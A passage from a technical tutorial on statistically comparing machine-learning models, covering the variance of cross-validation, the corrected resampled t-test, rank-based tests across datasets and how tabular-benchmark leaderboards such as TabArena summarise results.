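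Even a single run of cross-validation, in which every patient is in one test fold, has a dependence problem. A patient in the first test fold is a training patient for all the other folds. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets of 240 patients have 180 in common, so an unusual patient can affect several predictors at once. Bates and colleagues describe this with three numbers. Let a₁ be the variance of the error on one patient, a₂ the covariance between the errors on two patients in the same fold, and a₃ the covariance between the errors on two patients in different folds. With n patients, m of them in each fold, the variance of the cross-validation score is

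$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{a_1+(m-1)\,a_2+(n-m)\,a_3}{n}$$

The usual standard error uses only a₁/n. On the hospital's table, with an error rate of 20%, a₁ is 0.16 and the standard error is 2.3 points. But for 300 patients and five folds, the weights on a₂ and a₃ are 0.197 and 0.8, much larger than the weight of 1/300 on a₁. If both covariances were only 0.001, a correlation of about 0.006 between the errors on any two patients, the variance would nearly triple and the standard error would be 3.9 points.

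It would help to estimate a₂ and a₃ from the data, but Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that one run of cross-validation can't supply an unbiased estimate of this variance. The reason is fairly simple. Let μ be the average error. The data provide three kinds of products: the error on a patient multiplied by itself, by the error on another patient in the same fold, and by the error on a patient in a different fold. Their expected values are

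$$a_1+\mu^2,\qquad a_2+\mu^2,\qquad a_3+\mu^2$$

To get the variance, a researcher has to combine these with the weights in the first formula. Those weights add up to 1, so the result also includes μ². Removing it would take a separate estimate of μ², which requires two independent errors, and cross-validation on one dataset doesn't produce such a pair.

Confidence intervals can be much too narrow when the features far outnumber the cases. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 cases with 1,000 features, only four of which affected the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on its weights. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and the true variance was about 2.65 times the usual estimate.

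### The corrected t-test

Suppose the deep model leads the baseline by 1.5 points on average over the 30 splits, and the 30 differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. An ordinary paired t-test divides the average by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{1.5}{3/\sqrt{30}}=\frac{1.5}{0.55}\approx 2.74,\qquad p\approx 0.01$$

Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction in 2003. By the earlier variance formula, the average of K scores has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), where σ² is the variance of one score and ρ is the correlation between the scores from two splits. The scores also vary less among themselves than they would on fresh patients, so their sample variance S² is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). Putting the two together gives

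$$\mathrm{SE}^2=S^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)\approx S^2\left(\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

The last step sets ρ equal to the share of patients in each test set, here one third, so that ρ/(1 − ρ) is 100/200. The hospital's gap then looks very different:

$$t=\frac{1.5}{3\sqrt{\frac{1}{30}+\frac{100}{200}}}=\frac{1.5}{2.19}\approx 0.68,\qquad p\approx 0.5$$

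The corrected 95% interval for the gap runs from −3.0 to 6.0 points, while the ordinary one runs from 0.4 to 2.6. With the correction, the deep model would have to lead by about 4.5 points for the gap to be significant. This fits the earlier calculation that a test on 300 patients reliably detects only gaps of about 5 points or more.

More splits make the ordinary test more misleading. If the hospital ran 300 splits and found the same average and spread, the two tests would give these results:

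| Splits | Ordinary standard error | Ordinary t | Corrected standard error | Corrected t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 | 2.74 | 2.19 | 0.68 |
| 300 | 0.17 | 8.66 | 2.13 | 0.70 |

If the correlation is as large as the correction assumes, the ordinary test at the 5% level would show a significant difference between two equally good algorithms about 60% of the time with 30 splits and almost 90% of the time with 300.

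The ordinary test shows only whether the deep model would keep its lead if the hospital kept reshuffling the same 300 patients. With enough splits, the answer is certain for almost any pair of models, but it doesn't show how the models would compare on other patients.

### What the correction assumes

The correction assumes that the correlation between splits equals the test share, as the earlier prediction for repeated splits did. The true correlation can be lower or higher, and the theorem above implies that the hospital can't simply measure it on its own table. It can check how much the conclusion depends on the assumption:

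| Correlation between splits | Standard error of the gap | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary test) | 0.55 | 2.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| 1/3 (corrected test) | 2.19 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.05 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

The gap would be significant only if the correlation were below about 0.03, so the hospital can report that it found no reliable difference, even if the correction is far too strict.

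The correction is probably too strict for some networks, because Eve and colleagues found that repeated splits add more precision for unstable models than the correction assumes. But their measure of precision leaves out training instability. Two training sets that share many patients tend to produce predictors of similar quality, which raises the correlation.

The correction was also designed for random splits. In repeated three-fold cross-validation, the three test sets within one repeat share no patients, so applying the formula there is an approximation.

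### Which intervals contain the true error

Theory alone can't settle which of these methods to trust, so Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, tested 13 of them by counting how often their 95% intervals contained the true error. They used 19 sources of data. One was a large physics simulation, and they generated the other 18, some to resemble real tables. Most sources had 5.1 million rows, enough to draw 500 separate datasets of up to 10,000 rows and keep 100,000 more for measuring each predictor's true error.

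The corrected t interval did well with at least 25 random splits, as long as each split used 90% of the data for training. With a smaller training share, the interval is centred on the error of predictors trained on fewer examples, while the study was about predictors trained on the whole dataset. This is less of a problem if a benchmark's claim is explicitly about models trained on 200 patients.

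Two methods that measure the variation directly did well on datasets of 100 and 500 rows. The first is a procedure by Bates and colleagues, which they also call nested cross-validation, although its inner folds measure error and don't tune anything. It works like this:

1. Set one fold aside and run cross-validation on the remaining patients to estimate the error.
2. Train a predictor on all the remaining patients and score it on the fold set aside.
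3. Square the difference between the two results. This contains the error of the cross-validation estimate and the noise of the held-out fold.
4. Estimate the noise of the held-out fold from the spread of its patients' errors, and subtract it.
5. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions, and average.

This gets around the theorem because it uses more than a single run of cross-validation. In Bates and colleagues' simulations, which aimed for intervals that miss the average error of the algorithm 10% of the time, it came much closer than the usual method:

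| Simulated data | Usual interval misses | New interval misses | Width relative to the usual interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 20 features, harder task | 17% | 7% | 1.23 |
| 100 cases, 20 features, easier task | 12% | 5% | 1.47 |
| 90 cases, 1,000 features | 30% | 14% | 1.53 |
| 200 cases, 1,000 features | 22% | 10% | 1.66 |

The hospital's dataset has 13 features, so it is closer to the first two rows, where the usual interval is too narrow, but not by a large amount.

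The second method, *conservative-Z*, randomly splits the dataset into two halves and estimates the error in each. The halves share no patients, so the difference between their results is a fair measure of how much such estimates vary. Repeating the split with new halves makes this measure more stable. The method is conservative because it applies the variation measured for a study of 150 patients to a study of 300.

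Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend the following, with the number of fits that each method needs for one model:

| Dataset size | Method | Fits |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | nested cross-validation, five folds, 25 repeats | 625 |
| Up to 100 | conservative-Z, 25 pairs of halves, 10 splits each | 510 |
| Larger | corrected t, 25 splits with 90% for training | 25 |
| Larger | conservative-Z, 10 pairs of halves, 5 splits each | 105 |

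These counts exclude tuning, which multiplies them. The corrected t interval is therefore the practical choice for a table of 300 patients. A single holdout with 90% of the data for training was also fairly reliable, because a single split avoids overlap, but its intervals were much wider. The older 5×2 test, which Dietterich designed for comparing two algorithms on datasets of about this size, repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. It did noticeably worse when used to build an interval for one algorithm, partly because each model trains on only half of the data.

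The study leaves some doubt about the hospital's case. It tested intervals for the error of one algorithm, not for the gap between two. The same formulas apply to the per-patient difference between two models, and Bates and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that comparing two models is in some sense easier than estimating one model's error, but the study didn't check this. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested a tuned MLP only on datasets of 5,000 rows. Nested cross-validation, cut to three repeats to save computing time, did notably worse there than with simpler models. Every method did badly on three regression sources whose data had extreme outliers, heavy tails or strongly correlated features, so the researchers left them out of the main summary.

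### Two assays from a deep-learning win

In a drug discovery study, Mayr and colleagues compared deep networks with older methods on more than 1,300 assays, each a laboratory test of whether compounds have some biological effect. They concluded that deep learning significantly outperformed all its competitors. A test across all assays comparing a plain network with a support vector machine gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

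Robinson, Glen and Lee (2019), in *Validating the Validation*, reanalysed the results and set two assays side by side. The scores are AUCs from three-fold cross-validation:

| Assay | Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 100 compounds | network | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| A, 100 compounds | support vector machine | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| B, many compounds | network | 0.889 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.900 |
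| B, many compounds | support vector machine | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.929 |

The gap on assay A is more than three times the gap on assay B, but it is almost meaningless because nearly all the compounds in assay A are active. The second fold has 29 active compounds and one inactive, so the AUC is the share of the active compounds that the model ranks above the inactive one. The network ranked 18 above it (an AUC of 0.62), and the support vector machine ranked 28 above it (0.97). In the first fold, which has three inactive compounds, the 95% interval for the network's AUC runs from 0.035 to 0.94.

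Assay B has enough compounds for the interval in each fold to be about 0.01 wide, and the support vector machine won all three folds by 0.02 to 0.04. Robinson and colleagues point out that a standard error computed from three fold averages discards information about the uncertainty within each fold. The corrected t-test has the same weakness. On the published scores, it gives p ≈ 0.6 for assay A and p ≈ 0.06 for assay B. Assay B misses the usual threshold only because three splits are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. A researcher with only three splits should therefore also calculate an interval from the individual test cases.

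The study's tiny p-value came from combining more than a thousand assays (the next section covers such tests), and it doesn't measure the size of the network's advantage. Robinson and colleagues estimated that the network beat the support vector machine on 50.1% to 56.4% of assays (95% interval), so using only the network would have meant using the worse model on nearly half of them. Among assays with more than 1,000 test compounds, the support vector machine won 62.5%. These models are now old and the comparison didn't include boosted trees, so the result doesn't show which method to use today.

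### Deciding beforehand which gap matters

A gap has *practical significance* if it is large enough to change what somebody does. *Practically Significant Method Comparison Protocols for Machine Learning* (Ash, Wognum and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for drug discovery that recommend assessing both statistical and practical significance. Its example uses a dataset of 2,173 compounds and their solubility in water to compare LightGBM with two versions of ChemProp, a neural network that represents molecules as graphs. One version was trained on solubility alone and the other on several properties together.

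Chemists often want compounds with a solubility above 100 micromolar, so Ash and colleagues used that threshold to classify each compound's predicted solubility as soluble or not. *Precision* is the share of compounds predicted to be soluble that are soluble, and *recall* is the share of soluble compounds that the model predicts to be soluble.

| Gap | Average error (log units) | R² | Precision | Recall |
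|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChemProp (solubility alone) minus LightGBM | −0.07 | +0.15 | −0.01 | +0.17 |
| ChemProp (several properties) minus ChemProp (solubility alone) | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.08 |

A chemist might not know what to make of an average error that is 0.07 log units lower. The recall column is easier to use because it shows that a project using LightGBM as the filter would throw away 17 more of every 100 soluble compounds. The second row shows the risk of relying on a general score, since the two versions of ChemProp have the same R² (the share of variation they explain) but one misses 8 more of every 100 soluble compounds.

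When researchers can't tell how large a gap would matter, they can divide the gap they measured by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is called *Cohen's d*, and the usual cutoffs for small, medium and large effects are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Ash and colleagues recommend this only as a last resort. Cohen's d also depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses, since scores from small test sets vary more and make any gap look smaller.

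Results should also be compared with the score of a model that always predicts the most common class or the training average, which shows how much of a score requires no learning. Measurement noise limits how low a model's error can credibly be. Repeated measurements of a drug's potency typically differ by a factor of about two, or 0.3 log units, so Ash and colleagues recommend questioning any model with a smaller average error than that.

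### How independent 25 scores are

The guidelines recommend five repeats of five-fold cross-validation for datasets of 500 to 100,000 molecules, with the same splits for every method. Ash and colleagues then run a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which accounts for some splits being harder than others, followed by Tukey's test for each pair of methods. Ten methods make 45 pairs, and about two would look significant by chance at the 5% level even if all ten methods were equally good. Tukey's test raises the threshold so that the chance of any false claim stays at 5%.

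That guarantee requires independent scores, and Ash and colleagues describe the 25 scores as sufficiently independent. This is hard to reconcile with the corrected test. In five-fold cross-validation the test-to-training ratio is 1/4, so the correction multiplies the standard error by

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/25+1/4}{1/25}}\approx 2.7$$

The uncorrected test would then find a difference between two equally good methods about 45% of the time. Ash and colleagues support their choice with an experiment in which five repeats of five folds approximated the variance from Bates and colleagues' nested procedure reasonably well, and better than Dietterich's 5×2 test did. That result could be specific to the models and datasets they used, and it doesn't remove the overlap. Ash and colleagues also advise against repeated random splits because the scores depend on one another, but Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues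 found that the corrected interval worked well with those splits. For small datasets, it is safer to keep the 25 splits and apply the correction.

The main solubility result would still hold if its interval were 2.7 times wider. The interval for the recall gap between ChemProp and LightGBM runs from 0.15 to 0.19, and widening it gives roughly 0.12 to 0.22, which is still far from zero. A widened interval is more likely to include zero when the gap is small, such as the 0.02 difference in precision between the two versions of ChemProp.

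*A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) presents the guidelines' 25-score protocol as a practical default. *Do Larger Models Really Win in Drug Discovery?* (2026) instead uses five-fold cross-validation and draws 1,000 random resamples of the held-out predictions. It calls a gap significant if the 95% interval of the resampled gaps excludes zero, and it adjusts for the number of comparisons. This method accounts for the noise from a finite set of test molecules and keeps the two models' predictions paired. But the resampling doesn't retrain the models, so the interval doesn't include the variation from new training samples or seeds.

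### Reporting that no difference is detectable

A result of p ≈ 0.5 doesn't show that two models are equally good. To claim that, the hospital needs a margin, the smallest gap that would affect its choice, and it should fix this before it sees the results. Suppose it decides that a deep model is worth the extra maintenance only if it diagnoses at least 3 more patients in every 100 correctly. It can then compare the interval for the gap with the margin:

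| 95% interval for the gap | What the hospital can report |
|---|---|
| 4 to 8 points | The deep model is better by enough to matter. |
| 1 to 6 points | The deep model is better, but perhaps not by enough to matter. |
| 0.5 to 2 points | The deep model is better, but not by enough to matter. |
| −2 to 2 points | Any difference is too small to matter. |
| −3 to 6 points | The data can't show whether there is a difference that matters. |

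The last row is the hospital's own result. "No significant difference" describes both of the last two rows, but only the fourth row supports choosing the simpler model on the grounds that it performs as well. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, the hospital would need about 670 patients for the interval to extend less than 3 points on each side.

Many published claims probably belong in the last row, since Christodoulou and colleagues couldn't rule out a tie in most of the medical-imaging papers they assessed. Their measure, the probability that the runner-up is at least as good as the winner, is useful to report because readers can interpret it without knowing any statistics. Readers can't tell from a bolded top score whether a result belongs in the first row or the last.

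### Signed-rank tests in BeyondArena

Some large benchmarks run significance tests on each dataset. *Beyond IID* reports that pretrained models significantly outperformed the others on half of BeyondArena's 142 datasets. For datasets with more than three outer splits, it uses a Wilcoxon signed-rank test at the 5% level. The test ranks the differences between two models by size, ignoring their signs, and then compares the ranks of the positive and negative differences. For datasets with three splits or fewer, a model has to win every split.

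The signed-rank test doesn't require the differences to follow a normal distribution, but in its usual form it does require them to be independent, so overlap between splits is as much of a problem as it is for the t-test. The problem is worst on the smallest datasets, which have the most splits. A table like the hospital's would have 60 splits of 300 patients. If the correlation between splits were one third, as the correction assumes, an uncorrected test would find a difference between two equally good models on about 70% of such tables. With nine splits, as most larger datasets have, it would do so on about 35%.

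These are rough upper estimates. They come from the t-test, which behaves much like the signed-rank test here, and the true correlation may be lower for unstable networks. A model also has to beat all the others to count as the winner, which is harder than beating one. Still, some of the datasets counted as clear wins may be ties. If so, the share of datasets on which a pretrained model matched its best rival, 20%, is probably too low, and the count of 42 datasets on which pretrained models clearly lost is probably too high. The average errors and Elo ratings don't depend on these tests, so the objection doesn't affect them.

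A simple remedy would be to apply the corrected t-test to the same splits. Another would be to report the average gap on each dataset with a corrected interval and judge wins only by comparing the models across datasets.

### What a results table should state

A reader needs enough information to tell what was measured, how much of the gap could be chance, and whether it would matter. For the hospital's comparison, this would take about ten lines:

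| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Patients per fit | 200 for training, 100 for testing |
| Splits | ten repeats of stratified three-fold, the same for both models |
| Tuning | 100 configurations each, five-fold inner validation |
| Models and versions tried | one deep model, one baseline |
| Average accuracy | 80.0% and 78.5% |
| Average gap | 1.5 points |
| Standard deviation of the gap over splits | 3.0 points |
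| 95% interval for the gap | −3.0 to 6.0 points, corrected for overlapping splits |
| Smallest gap that matters, fixed beforehand | 3 points |
| Failed training runs | none |

The line on models and versions matters because an interval computed for the winner doesn't reveal how many versions the researcher tried.

Researchers can also publish each model's prediction for every patient in every split. This small file lets readers calculate a different interval or add another model to the comparison without refitting the first two.

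## Combining results from many small datasets

The hospital's 300 patients are too few to show whether a deep model with a 1.5-point lead is really better, and reshuffling them doesn't help. Fifty datasets of that size could give a clearer answer, because chance favours the deep model on some and the baseline on others, and these errors partly cancel. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives an extreme example in which algorithm A beats algorithm B on each of 1,000 datasets, but no single difference is significant. Luck could explain any one win, but if the algorithms were equally good, the probability of A winning all 1,000 would be only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

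### What the average describes

Let s be the standard error of the gap on one dataset, and let τ be the standard deviation of the true gaps between datasets. With N independent datasets, the average gap has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average gap})=\frac{\tau^2+s^2}{N}$$

On the hospital's table, the standard error s was about 2.2 points. If the true gap were the same on every table, averaging over 50 such tables would reduce the standard error to 2.2/√50 = 0.31 points, and an average lead of 1.5 points would be nearly five standard errors from zero. If the true gaps vary between tables with a standard deviation of τ = 3 points, the standard error is 0.53 points and the same lead is 2.9 standard errors.

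More splits per dataset reduce s but not τ. Measuring every gap perfectly would lower the standard error only from 0.53 to 0.42, and adding 27 datasets would lower it by the same amount.

Statistical testing is simpler across many datasets than on one, because each dataset contributes a single number and the overlap between its splits no longer matters. Demšar points out that the splits are then used only to get a good estimate of each score.

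However, the conclusion is about the average over a collection of datasets, not any particular dataset. If the deep model leads by 1.5 points on average, τ = 3, and the gaps follow a normal distribution, the baseline would truly be better on about 31% of such datasets. A large collection can also make a small advantage highly statistically significant, as in the drug-discovery study that Robinson and colleagues reanalysed.

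### Five summaries of the same results

Suppose three models have these error rates on six invented datasets:

| Dataset | Deep model | Boosted trees | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.0% | 20.1% | 22.0% |
| B | 15.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% |
| C | 10.0% | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| D | 24.0% | 25.0% | 27.0% |
| E | 8.0% | 9.0% | 12.0% |
| F | 45.0% | 25.0% | 26.0% |

The deep model wins by a tiny margin on A, ties on B and fails badly on F. The usual summaries disagree about which model is best:

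| Summary | Deep model | Boosted trees | Logistic regression | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 20.3% | 17.7% | 19.3% | trees |
| Average rank | 1.42 | 1.92 | 2.67 | deep |
| Wins (a tie counts half) | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | deep |
| Elo, relative to the trees | +143 | 0 | −218 | deep |
| Improvability | 7.4% | 5.4% | 13.9% | trees |

For the average rank, the best model on a dataset gets 1, the next gets 2, and tied models share the average of their places. If one model beats another with probability p, the gap between their Elo ratings is

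$$\Delta=400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and a fitting procedure finds the ratings that best match all the pairs at once. *Improvability*, which *TabArena* introduced, is the percentage by which the best model's error is lower than the given model's:

$$\text{improvability}=\frac{\text{error}-\text{best error}}{\text{error}}\times100\%$$

| Summary | Tiny gap on A | Tie on B | Failure on F |
|---|---|---|---|
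| Mean error | almost no effect | no effect | decides the order |
| Average rank | a full place | shared place | last place, however large the error |
| Wins | a full win | half a win each | one win lost |
| Elo | a full win | half a win each | two comparisons lost |
| Improvability | 0.5% for the trees | 0% for both | 44% for the deep model |

If the deep model's error on F had been 30% instead of 45%, its mean error would have fallen to 17.8%, almost the same as the trees', and its improvability would have been 2.8%, the best of the three. Its rank, wins and Elo would not have changed.

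Averaging errors across datasets also gives a 1-point gap the same weight at 2% error as at 40%. Improvability adjusts for this but can overcorrect on easy datasets, where cutting the error from 0.2% to 0.1% counts as much as cutting it from 40% to 20%.

Another weakness of ranks and Elo is that they depend on which other models are in the benchmark. If the benchmark added four more boosted-tree models, each slightly worse than the original on every dataset, the deep model would drop from third to seventh place on F. Its average rank would worsen to 2.08, and the original boosted-tree model would come out ahead with 1.92, even though neither model's errors had changed.

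The choice of summary matters just as much on real leaderboards. In *TabArena*'s full table from 2025, the tuned and ensembled RealMLP had the highest Elo rating (1569) but the lowest error on only one of the 51 datasets. The tuned and ensembled TabPFNv2 had a rating of 1414 but the lowest error on 11 datasets. TabPFNv2 could run on only 33 datasets, and the benchmark gave it the scores of a default random forest on the rest. The Elo rating is more useful for choosing one safe model for many tasks, while the number of wins is more useful for deciding which models to try on a small table.

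TabArena also reports two measures that limit how much a model's failures affect its overall result. The *harmonic mean rank* favours models that rank near the top on some datasets, and TabPFNv2 did best on it. The *normalised score* gives the best method on each dataset 1 and the median method 0. It raises any lower score to 0, so a very poor result counts the same as a median one.

### The same advantage, different Elo ratings

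Suppose a deep model is truly 0.5 points more accurate than a baseline on every dataset, and the measured gap has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The deep model wins on a dataset if the noise doesn't reverse its lead, which has probability Φ(0.5/3) ≈ 57%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. That win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 46 points.

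The noise depends mainly on the number of test cases. If the models disagree on 10% of cases, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

| Test cases per dataset | Noise in the gap | Wins | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 3 points | 57% | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1 point | 69% | 140 |
| 11,000 | 0.3 points | 95% | 520 |

On tables with 110 test cases, a model would need a true lead of 1.5 points to gain the 140 Elo points that a 0.5-point lead gains on tables with 1,000 test cases. Elo ratings therefore depend on dataset size as well as model quality, so a small rating gap on small datasets doesn't mean the models are almost equally good. Extra splits also increase the gap between two models' ratings, because they reduce noise.

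Real variation between datasets has a similar effect. If the true gaps average 0.5 points but vary by 3 points, the deep model wins on only 57% of datasets, even with perfect measurement. A model with an Elo lead of 46 could therefore have a small advantage everywhere, or be much better on some tables and much worse on others.

The average gap in points has no such bias. It would be near 0.5 in every row of the table, although with more noise on the small datasets. To detect a gap of that size with 80% power, a benchmark would need about 280 datasets if the noise is 3 points and about 30 if it is 1 point. It would need more if the true gaps vary between datasets.

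### Tests across datasets

Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two models over several datasets, using one gap per dataset instead of one per split. In the invented results, the tie on B drops out (with an even number of ties, their ranks would be split between the two sums). The five remaining gaps between the deep model and the trees, ranked by size, have ranks 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4 and 5. The ranks of the deep model's wins add up to 10. The trees get 5 for their win on F, whether they won by 3 points or by 20.

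A paired t-test uses the sizes of the gaps, so the same failure moves the average gap to 2.7 points in favour of the trees and raises its standard error to 3.5. The difference is not significant in either test. With five gaps, the Wilcoxon test could not have given a significant result, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

In a worked example, Demšar compares two versions of C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 14 datasets. One version uses the default value of a setting and the other tunes it. The ranks of the tuned version's wins sum to 93 and those of its losses to 12, which gives p ≈ 0.01.

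The *sign test* counts wins and ignores the sizes of the gaps. This makes it weaker than the Wilcoxon test, but it doesn't assume that a 1-point gap means the same thing on different datasets. With the two ties split evenly, the tuned version won 11 of 14, which is just enough for significance at the 0.05 level in Demšar's table, although an exact calculation gives p ≈ 0.057. Rounding scores creates ties, which weaken the Wilcoxon test too.

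Some researchers count only the wins that are significant on a single dataset. Demšar argues that this makes a comparison less reliable. In the Elo example with 1 point of noise, the better model would win about 35 of 50 datasets, which is enough for a significant sign test. But only three or four of those wins, and at most one loss, would be significant individually, and the other datasets would count as ties.

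For more than two models, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It asks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if all k models were equally good:

$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

Here N is the number of datasets and R_j is the average rank of model j. If the models are equally good, every average rank should be near (k + 1)/2 and the statistic near k − 1. Four versions of C4.5 with average ranks of 3.14, 2.89, 2.00 and 1.96 on the 14 datasets gave a statistic of 9.28, which is significant.

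The *Nemenyi test* then looks for the pairs that differ. Two average ranks must be at least a *critical difference* apart, which for these four versions is

$$2.569\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}=2.569\sqrt{\frac{4\times5}{6\times14}}\approx1.25$$

The largest difference was only 1.18, so the Nemenyi test couldn't identify which versions differed. Comparing each tuned version only with the default lowers the critical difference to 1.16, and the version with both settings tuned then differs significantly from the default. But the researcher has to decide to make only these comparisons before seeing the results. The critical difference falls with more datasets and rises with more models. For ten models, it is 3.6 ranks on 14 datasets and 1.9 on 51. García and Herrera (2008) propose more powerful procedures for comparing every pair of models.

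### The 121 datasets of 2014

The well-known study *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* (Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues, 2014) compared 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 datasets to find which was best. Almost all the datasets came from the UCI repository. They had between 10 and 130,064 examples, and nearly two thirds had 1,000 or fewer.

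A random forest came first, with an average rank of 32.9 out of 179 and an average accuracy of 82.0%. Another version of it ranked 33.1 with 82.3% accuracy, followed by a support vector machine at 36.8 and 81.8%. The paper called random forests "clearly the best family" of classifiers. But the top forest beat the support vector machine on 56 datasets, lost on 55 and tied on 10, and the paper's t-test found no significant difference between the two.

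Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey (2016), in *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?*, found that Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had tuned each classifier by training it on one half of a dataset and scoring it on the other, then run four-fold cross-validation on the whole dataset. Half of the test examples had therefore already been used to choose the settings. The four test sets also overlapped. On the smallest dataset, trains, together they contained only four of the ten examples, and two of those appeared three times.

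In addition, the average accuracies left out datasets on which a classifier had failed to run, so each classifier had a slightly different set. Wainberg and colleagues recalculated the averages on the datasets that all of the top eight had completed:

| Classifier | Published accuracy | Same datasets for all eight | Failed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme learning machine (a neural network) | 81.96% | 81.84% | 7 |
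| Random forest, second by rank | 82.30% | 81.78% | 1 |
| Random forest, first by rank | 81.96% | 81.32% | 0 |
| Support vector machine | 81.81% | 81.30% | 2 |

The neural network now had the highest average, by an insignificant 0.06 points. It also had the most failures, which this calculation doesn't penalise.

For their t-tests, Fernández-Delgado and colleagues replaced missing results with 82%, the average accuracy of the top-ranked random forest. Wainberg and colleagues objected that this would make a classifier that failed on every dataset look as good as the best forest. With failures excluded, a Wilcoxon test comparing that forest with the support vector machine gave p = 0.8. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues also argued that the forest won by larger margins than it lost, with margins totaling 193.8 points for wins and 139.8 for losses. Those figures were for the other forest, and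 the top-ranked forest's totals were 220.4 and 219.6, an average lead of about 0.007 points per dataset.

The reply doesn't show that the three methods are equally good. If the gap between two methods had a noise standard deviation of 3 points on each dataset, the smallest average difference that 121 datasets could reliably detect would be about 0.8 points, or more if the true gap varied between datasets. The claim about families was weaker still, because three of the five best classifiers were the same random forest program with different settings, and a family's average depends on how many weak variants the researchers include. These models are now mostly of historical interest, but averaging each model's results over a different set of datasets would distort a leaderboard today in the same way.

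### What leaderboard intervals leave out

TabArena calculates a 95% interval for each Elo rating by bootstrapping. A bootstrap over datasets would resample the 51 datasets many times, recalculate the ratings each time, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. TabArena uses 100 rounds, so each limit is approximate because it depends on the two or three most extreme rounds at that end.

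The top three ratings in its 2025 table, with all models included, overlap:

| Model (tuned and ensembled) | Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1569 | 1542–1595 |
| TabM | 1552 | 1523–1573 |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 1506–1561 |

TabM came first on the main leaderboard. Elo ratings depend on a model's opponents, so adding the two pretrained models here may explain the change.

*TabArena* describes its method as following Chatbot Arena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, but doesn't specify whether each resampling round draws whole datasets or individual pairwise results. Its 44 entries produce 946 pairwise comparisons on every dataset, and an unusual dataset affects many of them. Treating the comparisons as independent would therefore make the confidence intervals too narrow.

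Even a bootstrap over datasets doesn't cover several sources of error:

- It draws only from the chosen collection. Since TabArena excludes tables with fewer than 500 training rows, no round can include one like the hospital's.
- Every model has one fixed set of 200 random configurations, so the intervals omit the luck of that draw. TabArena's researchers acknowledge this.
- An interval for each rating isn't an interval for the gap between two models, which should compare them on the same resampled datasets.

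TabArena also ran Friedman and Nemenyi tests. The group of top models that did not differ significantly always included at least one deep model and one boosted-tree model. This result is more useful than the ranking of the top three models.

### Overlapping collections and repeated use

The formula for the average gap assumes independent datasets. Five of the 121 datasets in the 2014 study are different prediction tasks on roughly the same hundred bridges in Pittsburgh, and four describe heart patients at four hospitals. If a benchmark has 50 datasets in ten families of five, and the gaps within a family have a correlation of 0.5, its average is only as precise as that of

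$$\frac{50}{1+(5-1)\times0.5}\approx17$$

independent datasets.

Benchmarks also share datasets with one another. The 13 earlier studies that TabArena surveyed list 1,619 datasets in total, but only 1,053 different names. Two benchmarks that agree may therefore rest partly on the same datasets, and a review that counts them as independent overstates the certainty of the result.

Repeated use of one benchmark can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a model, each exactly as good as the baseline, on the same 51 datasets, with 3 points of noise in each measured gap. Averaging over the datasets reduces each model's noise to about 0.3 points, and the best of 20 is expected to be 1.87 standard deviations above the average. The team would therefore expect to see a false lead of about 0.55 points, even if it never trained on a test row. This is larger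 than the true advantage in the Elo example.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TABRELIBENCH*, ranked 11 pretrained models on 241 OpenML datasets and compared the order with TabArena's leaderboard of 5 October 2026. The leading models were largely the same, but several swapped places. Overfitting to TabArena is one possible reason, although the researchers note that the datasets and procedures also differ. The order also depended on the measure: in classification, LimiX-2 had the best average rank for accuracy, while TabPFNv3.5 had the best for the Brier score, which also takes the predicted probabilities into account. All 11 pretrained models ranked ahead of the baselines on both measures, so their lead over the baselines was more consistent than the order among the top models.

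### Too few datasets to explain the differences

Showing that one model is better on average is easier than explaining which kinds of datasets it is better on, because each dataset provides only one observation for the explanation. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn that TabArena's 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for regression, are too few for statistical models that include many dataset properties as variables. Using more splits of each dataset makes its observation more precise but doesn't add new observations.

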